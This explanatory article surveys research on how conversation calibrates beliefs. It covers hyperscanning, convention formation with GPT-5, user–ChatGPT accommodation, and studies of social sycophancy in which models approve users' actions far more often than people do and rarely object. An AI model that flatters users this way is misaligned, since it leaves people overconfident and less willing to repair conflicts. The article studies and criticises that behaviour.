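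But across pairs of students, similarity in brain activity correlated only weakly with similarity in beliefs (0.09), so either one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Sievers and colleagues also caution that their statistics apply only to these clips and groups. More importantly, they measured agreement, not accuracy. Nine groups watched the same clips and settled on different stories, so they cannot all have been right.

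Some students helped their groups align, while others hindered alignment. Students whom the others saw as high-status talked more, gave more orders and were more likely to respond to a suggestion with "Really?" Their groups rated them as more influential but ended up less aligned. Sievers and colleagues suggest that people agreed with them in public without being convinced.

Students who were central in their year's social network, which the researchers had mapped with a survey, were more likely to ask others to clarify what they meant and less likely to propose changes to other people's suggestions. Groups with more of these students aligned more, especially when they talked a lot. The central students also moved towards their groups more than other students did.

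The central students were not necessarily better for calibration. An overconfident group may need a sceptical "Really?", and Sievers and colleagues acknowledge that openness to influence may be less desirable when a problem has a correct solution.

### Friends diverge and strangers converge

More synchrony does not always mean a better conversation. In *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge in conversation*, Speer, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues (2024) scanned 30 pairs of friends and 30 pairs of strangers while each pair took turns answering prompts meant to build closeness. The strangers' brain activity and language grew more similar over the conversation, while the friends' grew less similar and the friends covered more topics. Strangers enjoyed the conversation more when it looked more like one between friends.

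Falk, a co-author, adds that the friends started out more in sync. They may already have had enough common ground to explore something new. Exploring more widely could help with calibration by giving people more chances to find a reason for doubt, but the researchers measured enjoyment, not whether anyone became more accurate.

In *Finding agreement*, much the same team (Speer, Sened and colleagues, 2026) had 60 pairs discuss pressing social problems and told them either to persuade their partner or to compromise. The pairs told to compromise covered more topics and a wider range of mental states, as judged from the scans, and agreed more at the end. The wider exploration statistically accounted for part of the instructions' effect on agreement.

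People told to compromise may report more agreement simply because that was their task, which could explain some of this result. The researchers also assigned the instructions but not the amount of exploration, so something else about trying to compromise may have produced the agreement. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people can compromise between a true claim and a false one.

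### Does synchrony improve calibration?

Synchrony might help people become better calibrated. It might also be a by-product of conversations that improve calibration for other reasons, or just a sign that two people are paying attention to the same thing.

Neural synchrony seems to require some understanding, not just hearing the same sounds. The review *Two-Person Neuroscience and Naturalistic Social Communication* describes an experiment in which Stephens and colleagues found that a listener's brain activity followed the speaker's when the listener understood the story, but not when the speaker used a language the listener didn't know. Synchrony doesn't require back-and-forth conversation, however. *Neural synchrony is shaped by both relationship type and task demands* (Dolan, 2025) covers a study which found that watching something together can produce more synchrony than active cooperation.

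People can also be similar before they meet. *Neural Similarity Predicts Whether Strangers Become Friends* reports that people whose brains responded alike to film clips before they met were more likely to be friends eight months later. Friends' conversations may therefore have little to do with why they see the world in the same way. This is a problem for studies that compare friends with strangers, but less so for Sievers and colleagues, who scanned people before and after they talked and assigned them to groups at random as far as schedules allowed.

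Conversation may synchronise people's brain activity even when it gives them no shared view of what they are watching. In *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, 27 pairs who knew each other watched two cartoon episodes together and chatted about unrelated topics in between. Their brain activity was more synchronised in one region during the second episode, and the increase was larger than in fake pairs. But the researchers did not correct for the number of brain areas they tested, so the result could be a false positive. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one positive result on average even if there were no real effect.

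Another problem with hyperscanning is that when two people hear the same words at the same time, their brains will respond together whether or not they influence each other. Comparing real pairs with fake pairs drawn from different conversations can't fully rule this out, because the people in a fake pair haven't heard the same words. Berni et al. (2026) tried to separate the activity that a task produces in both people from the coupling that remains afterwards. The remaining coupling consistently involved an area above and behind the right ear that researchers link to understanding other people. It may reflect more than a shared reaction, but it would also include any shared reaction that the researchers failed to model.

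Talking also moves the jaw and head, which disturbs the recordings, and researchers have many defensible ways to clean and analyse them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dyadic Neural Synchronization*, recorded EEG from 31 pairs of labmates and used three measures of synchrony across four frequency bands. They found weaker synchrony online than in person, and stronger synchrony when people could respond to each other than when one of them only listened. Yet typed chat also produced high synchrony. This would be encouraging for text-based AI if it reflected mutual understanding, but it could also arise because both people were doing very similar things, alternating between reading and typing on their phones.

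To show that synchrony improves calibration, researchers would have to vary synchrony without changing what people say, then test those people on questions with known answers. None of these studies did that. They show that conversation can make people more alike, as it also did in Boulder and Colorado Springs.

### Grounding and repair

Two people can correct each other only if they are talking about the same thing. Psychologists use the term "grounding" for the work of making sure that they are. A speaker looks for signs that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, such as a nod, an "mm-hm" or a reply that makes sense. When the signs are missing or wrong, one of them makes a repair. The listener might ask "Which Sam?", or the speaker might say "No, I mean the Tuesday before."

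Repair can cast doubt on a claim as well as clear up words. Suppose the friend asks whether the colleagues knew that the employee was free for lunch. The friend may only want to follow the story and has not disagreed with anything, but the answer reveals that the employee never told anyone, which weakens the accusation.

An assistant can do much of this in writing by asking questions, restating what it has understood, and letting the user correct it. It cannot see a puzzled face in a typed chat, so it depends on the user to notice a misunderstanding and bother to correct it.

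People also save effort by using shorter references as they talk. Once the friend knows the story, "the lunch thing" is enough to refer to it. Psychologists study these shared names with tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that vaguely resemble people. One player describes a figure so that a partner can pick it out of a grid. Over several rounds, the player shortens a long description of a raised leg and outstretched arms to something like "ice skater".

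*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used this game to compare pairs of people, pairs of one person and OpenAI's GPT-5, and pairs of GPT-5 copies. The study kept data from 109 people, none of whom knew in advance whether their partner was human. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten figures, swapping roles, and both players learned after each round whether the choice was right.

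| Pair | Correct choices at the start | Correct choices by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

GPT-5 could clearly play the game, since two copies of it playing together became almost perfect. But it tended to describe shapes and angles where people saw skaters and dancers, and it often didn't adopt the short names people suggested. After a person described a figure successfully, later descriptions of that figure stayed closer to the person's description than they did after a failure, but success had no detectable effect when GPT-5 described a figure to a person.

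Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages became as short as people's, and its human partners could no longer reliably tell that it was an AI. Accuracy improved slightly but still fell well short of that of human pairs, so sounding like a person was not enough. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to start with similar ways of seeing the figures.

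The player who was choosing could not ask what a description meant, which people would normally do when one was unclear, so the game may understate how well people and assistants understand each other in open conversation. Models have also improved since GPT-5. Developers can train for this skill directly. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports clear gains from training models on examples of people settling on shorter names, though the models remained below human level.

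### Who adapts to whom

Accommodation in real conversations with ChatGPT goes both ways, but not equally. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed transcripts in eight languages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. Blevins measured accommodation as the probability that a reply contains a type of word when the previous message contained it, minus the overall probability that a reply contains it. For example, if ChatGPT used a negative word such as "not" in 50% of all its replies and in 71% of its replies to messages that contain one, it would score 0.21, about what Blevins found for negative words in English. Users scored 0.08 towards ChatGPT, and people in two collections of human conversation scored close to zero towards each other.

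Averaged over small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, ChatGPT scored 0.068 for adaptation and its users scored 0.035. People talking with people scored between 0.020 and 0.036, so users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to a person, while ChatGPT adapted about twice as much as they did. The gap was larger for common nouns, where ChatGPT scored 0.44 and its users 0.14. Some of that gap must arise because ChatGPT is answering questions, and it is difficult to answer a question about a contract without using the word "contract". Blevins tried to limit this effect by choosing English nouns that have synonyms.

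An earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), also found that models often match a conversation's style more closely than people do. The pattern across types of words differed from the human one, so the cause is probably different too. People who adopt a partner's words may also be adopting that partner's way of seeing the subject. A language model predicts likely text from the conversation so far, so it may repeat the user's style simply because that style is already in the text.

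Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, reached a less flattering conclusion about ChatGPT from the same source. They compared 15,881 WildChat conversations in English with 10,784 conversations between people from a collection called Topical-Chat. Their accommodation score runs from 0 to 1 and averages four kinds of similarity between one turn and the next:

- Lexical similarity is the number of different words that appear in both turns, divided by the number that appear in either. "Do you like superhero movies?" and the reply "Yes, I do like superhero movies. Do you like Marvel?" share five words out of eight, which gives 0.63.
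- Syntactic similarity compares how often the two speakers use small grammatical words.
- Pragmatic similarity compares how often they hedge, thank, apologise, affirm and say please.
- Emotional similarity compares how positive or negative the two turns are.

In both collections, accommodation fell sharply in the first 10 to 20% of the conversation. It then levelled off between people but kept falling between users and ChatGPT. Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret this as people settling into a balance they never find with ChatGPT, but their detailed figures only partly fit this pattern. Lexical similarity declined in 56% of conversations for ChatGPT and in 60% for the second speaker in the human pairs. The contrast was clearer for emotional tone, which ChatGPT matched less and less as conversations went on. Blevins, who measured how strongly each reply responds to the previous message, found no consistent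 rise or fall.

Mitiaeva and Xiao also used a trained program to score how much each turn expressed moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. ChatGPT's average stayed at about 0.40 throughout, while in conversations between people, moral content rose gradually through the middle third. Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that ChatGPT's moral tone is set in advance, whereas people work theirs out together. That would limit norm calibration, because a listener whose moral reactions never change tells the employee little about whether this message to the group chat would go too far. But an average over thousands of conversations can be flat even when many of them are not, and people who want help with an essay or code give ChatGPT little reason to express more moral values as the conversation continues.

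Their most surprising result concerns hedging and other softeners, such as apologies. When a person used more of them, the next turns tended to match better, but when ChatGPT did, they matched worse. The difference was statistically significant but very small. By the published coefficients, if a speaker went from using no softeners to using one in every 20 words, an accommodation score of 0.4 would rise by about 0.004 for a person and fall by about 0.006 for ChatGPT. The measures also overlap, since hedges and apologies count towards pragmatic similarity. If ChatGPT apologises at length and the user replies with a bare instruction, the score falls partly because of this overlap.

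The two collections also contain different kinds of conversation. The people in Topical-Chat were equals chatting about articles they had been given, while WildChat users were mostly asking an assistant for something. Mitiaeva and Xiao put the average length of a response at 1,008 words for ChatGPT and 63 for people, and a long answer can't share most of its words with a short question. To account for this, they compared the two speakers within each collection and checked that message length and changes of topic did not reverse their results. We still can't tell whether the remaining differences come from talking to an AI or from asking for help. Conversations in which people ask human experts for help would make a better comparison.

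### Users who describe themselves more like the chatbot

One experiment found that people's views of themselves changed after they talked with a chatbot, which goes well beyond matching its words. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, had people rate their own personality before and after a conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They randomly assigned people to discuss either personal or impersonal topics. The chatbot also filled in a personality questionnaire so that the researchers could compare its answers with the users'.

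After personal conversations with the chatbot, people described themselves as more like it, and longer conversations were followed by larger shifts. Because everyone shifted towards the same profile, they also became more alike. Those who shifted further tended to enjoy the conversation more. Li and colleagues link this partly to a stronger sense of shared reality with the chatbot, which suggests that people can feel some of that sense even when they know they are talking to an AI.

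Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that people shift towards human partners in the same way, even in a single conversation. But a person usually talks with many partners, who shift them in different directions, whereas one chatbot can shift a great many people in the same direction.

Another explanation is that talking about themselves to a pleasant listener made people feel better about themselves. A chatbot designed to be helpful probably describes itself as friendly, organised and calm, so people who began to see themselves more positively would have moved towards its profile without being influenced by its personality. The impersonal conversations don't rule this out, because those participants did not talk about themselves. A chatbot with unflattering traits, such as carelessness or irritability, would provide a better test. Under either explanation, the employee who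 wonders whether they were curt in Monday's meeting could come away with a changed view of their character but no new information about the meeting.

Li and colleagues also cite a finding that when people work with an AI that expresses its confidence, their own confidence tends to move towards the AI's. This would help them if the AI was well calibrated and mislead them if it wasn't.

### Brain studies of spoken conversation with AI

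Research on brain activity during conversation with current voice systems has barely begun. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of four men as they talked with systems built on models from OpenAI and Google. Two of the men took part in a spelling contest that became steadily harder, and the estimate of mental effort from their brain activity rose clearly in one of them. The researchers tried to detect silent agreement with what the AI said in the other two, which would be useful because people can go along with someone without being persuaded. But the signal fluctuated so much, even in the simple task used to train the detector, that they did not test it statistically in conversation.

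Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral researcher at Princeton, is studying how much it matters whether people think they are talking to a person. *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?* presents her preliminary results from 15 people, who each had 40 short spoken conversations in an fMRI scanner. They believed that some of their partners were human and others were chatbots, but all were language models with the same instructions to pretend to be human. People felt more connected to the supposed humans (2.72 against 2.40 on average) and rated those conversations as slightly better. Some complained that the chatbots kept repeating their words, although the "humans" ran on the same kind of system. Participants were about as polite to both and asked both about as many questions. These results cover only behaviour, and the brain analysis is still to come.

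An earlier experiment suggests that the label may affect brain activity as well. The Transmitter's *Social brain is duped by fake personal interactions* describes how 29 people listened to recordings, some of which they believed were live. Regions involved in understanding other minds were more active during the supposedly live speech, even when it was about a breakfast menu. People who know they are talking to an AI might show less of this response, though a voice that answers in real time is quite different from a recording.

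An assistant has no brain to scan, so it can't synchronise with a user in the way that two people can. But Sievers and colleagues compared people who had watched films at different times, and researchers could use the same method to study conversations with an assistant. They could ask people who have never met to discuss the same ambiguous clips with the same assistant, then check whether their interpretations and brain activity had become more alike. When groups of people discussed the clips, they reached different conclusions, so anyone who compared the groups could see that some must be wrong. If everyone who consulted the assistant came away with the same interpretation, there would be no disagreement to alert people to a mistake.

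## Disagreement and disapproval as corrective feedback

The friend may not accept the employee's story about the missed lunch, and may say so. How well such corrective feedback works depends partly on who objects.

### What gives an objection weight

People leave things out when they tell stories about themselves, often without noticing. The friend may remember the invitations the employee turned down, and a colleague may know that the group waited ten minutes by the lift. An assistant can ask what is missing, and a good question may help the employee remember, but the assistant can't supply a fact the employee never knew.

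Other people also have interests of their own. If the employee accuses a colleague of cruelty, the colleague will bring up everything that supports their own side. This defence will be as one-sided as the accusation, but the employee will hear a case they had no reason to make themselves. An assistant has no stake in the dispute over the lunch, although its developer has a stake in whether the employee keeps using it.

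Disapproval from people also has consequences. If the employee posts a pointed message in the group chat, colleagues can turn colder or stop inviting the employee to things. An assistant will answer the next message as patiently as the last, so the employee can ignore its disapproval without consequence, or open a new chat and tell the story more favourably until the assistant agrees.

The employee will also see these people again on Monday. The friend can ask how things went, and may remember that a feud at the employee's last job began the same way. Even an assistant that remembers the first conversation gets only the employee's version of what happened next.

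The same consequences can keep people quiet, so the people whose objections would carry the most weight are not always the most likely to object. A friend may nod along to avoid spoiling the evening, while a stranger on the internet can say anything.

### Perry's defence of social friction

Social friction is the disagreement, disapproval and misunderstanding that come with dealing with other people. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a short commentary in *Science*, that people are imperfectly attuned to one another and that the resulting friction is how relationships deepen and moral understanding develops. According to Michael's *Friction is Infrastructure* (2026), a blog post that an AI agent wrote and that gets Perry's first name wrong, she draws on older work in psychotherapy, where clients make progress by working through breakdowns in their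 relationship with the therapist, and on research into how children develop moral reasoning through disagreement.

Perry worries partly that someone who gets used to an AI companion that always takes their side may come to expect the same from people, and will have had little practice with those who don't. She told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that friction is part of how people learn to fit into their social world: "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it."

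The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar point on the panel that gave Harvard's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring’* its title. Boredom is a useful example because listeners show it without intending to correct anyone, which makes it hard to fake. A person may glance at the door when the employee goes through the lunch for the third time, but an assistant will respond attentively even to the thirtieth telling.

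One reply is that a lot of friction is simply bad. Michael's post quotes a version of this from an essay published under the name of an AI companion, Seven Verity: "Maybe it is just toxicity with a better publicist." The essay distinguishes disagreement, boundaries and repair after a quarrel from manipulation, scorekeeping and the silent treatment. An AI companion defending AI companions is not a neutral source, but the distinction is reasonable.

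Friction helps people calibrate when it is informative, whether or not it is kind. A cruel remark can be accurate, but employees learn nothing about their work from a manager who shouts at everyone whatever they do. The silent treatment is a little more informative, since it signals that something is wrong but not what. People can also learn the wrong lesson from friction. Someone whose colleagues leave them out because of their accent may conclude that they were rude.

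Perry's argument is therefore strongest when friction responds to what a person did and the person has a chance to work through it. In the therapy research, the benefit comes from working through the breakdown, and a breakdown that nobody repairs may just end the relationship. This doesn't rule out useful disagreement from an assistant. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor on the same panel as Véliz, asked whether people would turn down a chatbot they could adjust to serve their long-term goals. But today's assistants would first have to disagree with people when it matters.

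### How often assistants object

Perry's commentary accompanied the study by Cheng and colleagues that found people prefer affirming replies. In the first part of the study, they tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For the advice requests and the statements, another model judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned, explicitly objected, or did neither. The main measure was approvals as a share of approvals and objections combined.

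The headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", where the 49% is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved in 39% of explicit verdicts and the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 points (the article gives both 48 and 49). The models were therefore more than twice as likely as people to approve. Scientific American repeated the finding as "49 percent more likely", which wrongly suggests that the models approved only about 58% of the time.

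These figures leave out most of the replies, because most contained no explicit verdict. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives the counts for the advice requests, which make it possible to work out the shares of all replies:

| Who replied | Approved | Objected | Did neither | Approvals as a share of explicit verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |
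| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |

On this count too, the models approved about twice as often as people did, while people objected about six times as often as the models. Corrective feedback depends on telling people when they are wrong, and the models differed most from people in how rarely they did this.

The human replies came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. Reddit voters may well reward bluntness, so an ordinary person might object less often. The labels are also imperfect. Two human coders agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate approval from objection, but on 49% when they also had to separate implicit approval from neutrality.

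Cheng and colleagues chose r/AmITheAsshole posts on which the top comment had blamed the user. The models told these users that they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people, which follows from how the posts were chosen. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Other people do not always share Reddit's verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge posts from this kind of collection. The participants thought the user was in the wrong only 62% of the time. When a model had agreed with the top comment that the user was in the wrong, 27% of participants' judgments still cleared the user. A fairer human baseline would therefore be well above zero, though probably still below the models' 51%.

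The models approved of the potentially harmful actions in 47% of explicit verdicts on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues took these statements as single sentences from longer Reddit posts, and there is no human comparison for them. GPT-5 approved in 57% of its explicit verdicts, but it gave no explicit verdict in 92% of its replies, so it openly approved of about 4% of the statements.

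### Hearing approval or disapproval

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such replies affect people. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In one conflict, someone announces a pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read a reply that called it natural to share happy news, and others read one that called the announcement inconsiderate.

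In study 3, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to be polite in both cases.

| Study | Participants | Also varied | Feeling in the right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair the relationship |
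|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| 2b | 801 | Human or AI label | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 3 | 800 | Nothing else | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In study 3, the 25% difference is about one point on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.2 to 5.2, and the 10% difference is about half a point. Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which may partly explain the difference.

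The study had no neutral reply for comparison, so the difference may come more from the disapproving model talking people down than from the approving one talking them up. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. Likewise, if the employee asks an assistant whether the pointed message is fair and it only helps with the wording, the employee may conclude that the message is fair.

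It is also hard to say which group in study 3 ended up better calibrated. The researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have a point, and the disapproving model condemned everyone whatever they had done, so its objections were as uninformative as the other model's praise. The experiment shows that people adjust their view of themselves in response to feedback unrelated to how they behaved. That supports the worry about flattery, but it also supports the reply to Perry, because unfair criticism changes how people see themselves too.

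Neither tone nor label detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair. In study 2a, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, and approval and disapproval had much the same effects in either style. This suggests that an assistant can object warmly without making the objection less effective.

Research on shared reality lacked a test in which people get the same agreement from a supposed person or a supposed AI. Study 2b comes close to one. Participants trusted the supposed person more and rated the reply more highly, but the AI label did not make them less susceptible to approval. The conflicts were imaginary, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that reminding people they are talking to an AI would not protect them much.

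*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on 2,800 people who discussed a real dispute with a flattering model. They saw no label, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, a warning about sycophancy, or the same warning with a description of its harms. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

Participants in study 2b who thought the adviser was more objective also reacted more strongly to flattery. Yet people may be poor judges of objectivity. In written comments on studies 2a and 3, 7% of participants who had received approval and 8% of those who had received disapproval mentioned that the AI was objective or unbiased. The models' wording may help explain this. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong.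 The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Because the reply never said that the user was right, it was easy to mistake for analysis.

Besides preferring the approving replies, people trusted the source of those replies 6 to 9% more.

### Strangers, friends and intentions

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science* about the study, Meng accepts the main results and describes flattery as a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. But according to the longer excerpts in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng doubts that popular online comments and expert replies capture how people respond in real social life, where they often flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant might also seem less empathetic, and so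 be less appealing to use.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that the same user may treat it as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral outside opinion. They compared AI with strangers who had no stake in the conflict because many people see AI as neutral. Their results also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead. They leave open whether friends and relatives would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

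This is a good defence if the question is whether AI gives the neutral view that people expect from it. But if the employee would otherwise have talked to a friend, the friend is the right comparison, and it is not known how often friends object. Their rate could be closer to the models' 3% than to the strangers' 19%. That would make the models less unusual, but it would not change how approval affected people in the experiments.

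The experiments also measured what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. Someone who said they wouldn't apologise may have cooled down and apologised later. The participants were all English speakers in the US, so people elsewhere may react differently.

Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that the study may understate the problem. The chats in the experiment were brief, and her own research has found that models flatter people more as conversations get longer. She also mentioned research in which changing the pronouns or tone of a Reddit post could reverse a model's verdict.

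### Compared with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that decided without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,510 people that did include one. Each participant faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without AI, talked with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

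The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that an average of 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking with it than they did without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap between people with opposite leanings was about the same as without AI.

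The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot brings up facts and arguments that people had not considered. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 38% went against the user. Participants' accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. They also became more confident, so whether their calibration improved depends on whether accuracy or confidence rose more.

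The experiment shows that a chatbot can flatter people and still moderate their views, so a model's level of sycophancy alone doesn't determine its effect. But flattery about personal conflicts could still be harmful. None of the thirty decisions involved a quarrel from the participant's own life, and most gave people little reason to defend their character. The chatbot also had enough information about investing or tax to correct someone, but it would have none about the four colleagues.

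The two studies' findings on what people like also seem to conflict. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. However, that experiment compared two levels of flattery, while Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. People may want some approval, but not an unlimited amount.

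### Has social sycophancy fallen?

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, some of which dated from 2024. Newer results differ depending on whether researchers examined a model's arguments, tone or verdicts.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones available in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

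Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found high rates on Reddit conflicts too. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two ways: through the websites that the public uses and through the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. Their measure combines four behaviours:

- Validation means affirming the user's feelings or behaviour.
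- Indirectness means softening criticism or guidance.
- Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation without question.
- Moral sycophancy means clearing both sides when each describes the same conflict as their own.

| Model | Public website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
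| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the website than through the developer interface. Klem and Peters suspect that the companies' extra instructions make the public versions warmer, though their study could not test this. Researchers mostly use the developer interfaces, so they may underestimate how sycophantic the models are with ordinary users. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model or behaviour. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82% of conflicts through the developer interface and in only 43% on its website.

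These high scores may partly reflect politeness. Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments that told users they were in the wrong. The rewrites acknowledged the user's point of view but kept the verdict in 98% of cases. They corrected the user as clearly as the originals did, yet scored much higher for social sycophancy on a measure that shares three of the four behaviours above.

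Isley and colleagues therefore looked at verdicts alone. They gave models each conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of other people, and compared how much fault the models assigned. A model scores 1 for a conflict if it assigns the user less fault than the same person in the neutral account, 0 if it assigns the user more, and 0.5 if there is no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, showing no favouritism towards the user. The older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

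This test can't detect a model that is too lenient with everyone, because such a model would also score 0.5. It would clear both sides of a conflict and look highly sycophantic to Klem and Peters, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Leniency towards both sides isn't always a mistake. A teenager can be annoyed that there was no dinner, and a mother can go out for a drink with colleagues, without either having done anything wrong.

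None of these studies repeats Cheng and colleagues' test on newer models, so they don't measure how much the rate of approval has changed. Anthropic reports that it roughly halved sycophancy on relationship questions between two models, which suggests that a developer can reduce it. Three recent models showed almost no favouritism, which is also encouraging, though Llama 4 Scout is the only 2025 model that was given the same test. But a fair verdict corrects people only if they take it in, and the supporting arguments and soft wording around it may make it easier to miss.

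Tact may also help people to listen. Isley and colleagues showed 200 participants pairs of replies that both told a user they were in the wrong. Participants rated the tactful versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the user would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was just as strong among those who agreed that the user was at fault. The participants were judging someone else's conflict, however, and the employee may find even a tactful objection harder to accept when the conflict is their own.

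## What a listener's agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose the friend hears the whole story and agrees that the colleagues went to lunch without the employee on purpose. How much surer this should make the employee depends mostly on whether the friend would have agreed even if the employee had been wrong.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a response is its probability if the speaker is right divided by its probability if the speaker is wrong. If a friend agrees with the employee 80% of the time when the employee is right and 40% of the time when the employee is wrong, the friend's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2.

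Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds of a claim by this ratio. If the employee started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the friend's agreement raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The friend disagrees 20% of the time when the employee is right and 60% of the time when the employee is wrong, so an objection has a ratio of one third and lowers the employee's confidence from 50% to 25%.

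An assistant might agree 95% of the time when the employee is right and 90% of the time when the employee is wrong. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, enough to raise the employee's confidence in being right from 50% to 51%. An objection would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.5, and would lower that confidence from 50% to 33%. But when the employee is wrong, the assistant would object only one time in ten, compared with six in ten for the friend.

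The employee in our example started out 95% confident. The friend's agreement should raise that to 97%, and the friend's objection should lower it to 86%. The assistant's agreement should leave it at 95%. So one sensible objection shouldn't make a very confident person change their mind, though several independent ones might.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A likelihood ratio requires two rates: how often the listener agrees with people who are right, and how often with people who are wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that models approve of users far more often than people do, but this gives only an overall rate. A listener who agrees a lot might be hearing from many people who are right. A low rate of agreement doesn't make a listener informative either, because someone who agrees with 10% of what they hear, whether or not it is true, has a ratio of 1.

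The ratio also describes only the verdict, and a reply may contain facts and arguments that are useful in themselves. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the chatbot's moderating effect was larger when it stated more objective facts and raised a greater share of opposing arguments. The effect was also larger when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the correct answer, on questions that had one. The length of the chat and the number of questions the chatbot asked made no detectable difference. Someone who ignores an assistant's opinion can therefore still benefit from the facts it gives if they check them.

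### Five replies are not five friends

The employee might tell the story in five new chats and get agreement each time. If the employee treats each reply as agreement from an independent friend, the ratio of 2 applies five times, raising odds of 1 to 1 to 32 to 1, or 97%. With the assistant's true ratio, five replies justify odds of only 1.3 to 1, or 57%, so the employee would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

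Even 57% is too high, because it assumes that the five replies are independent. They come from the same model and rest on the same one-sided account, so an error in the first reply will probably recur in the others. If the later replies only repeat the first, the employee should stay at 51%.

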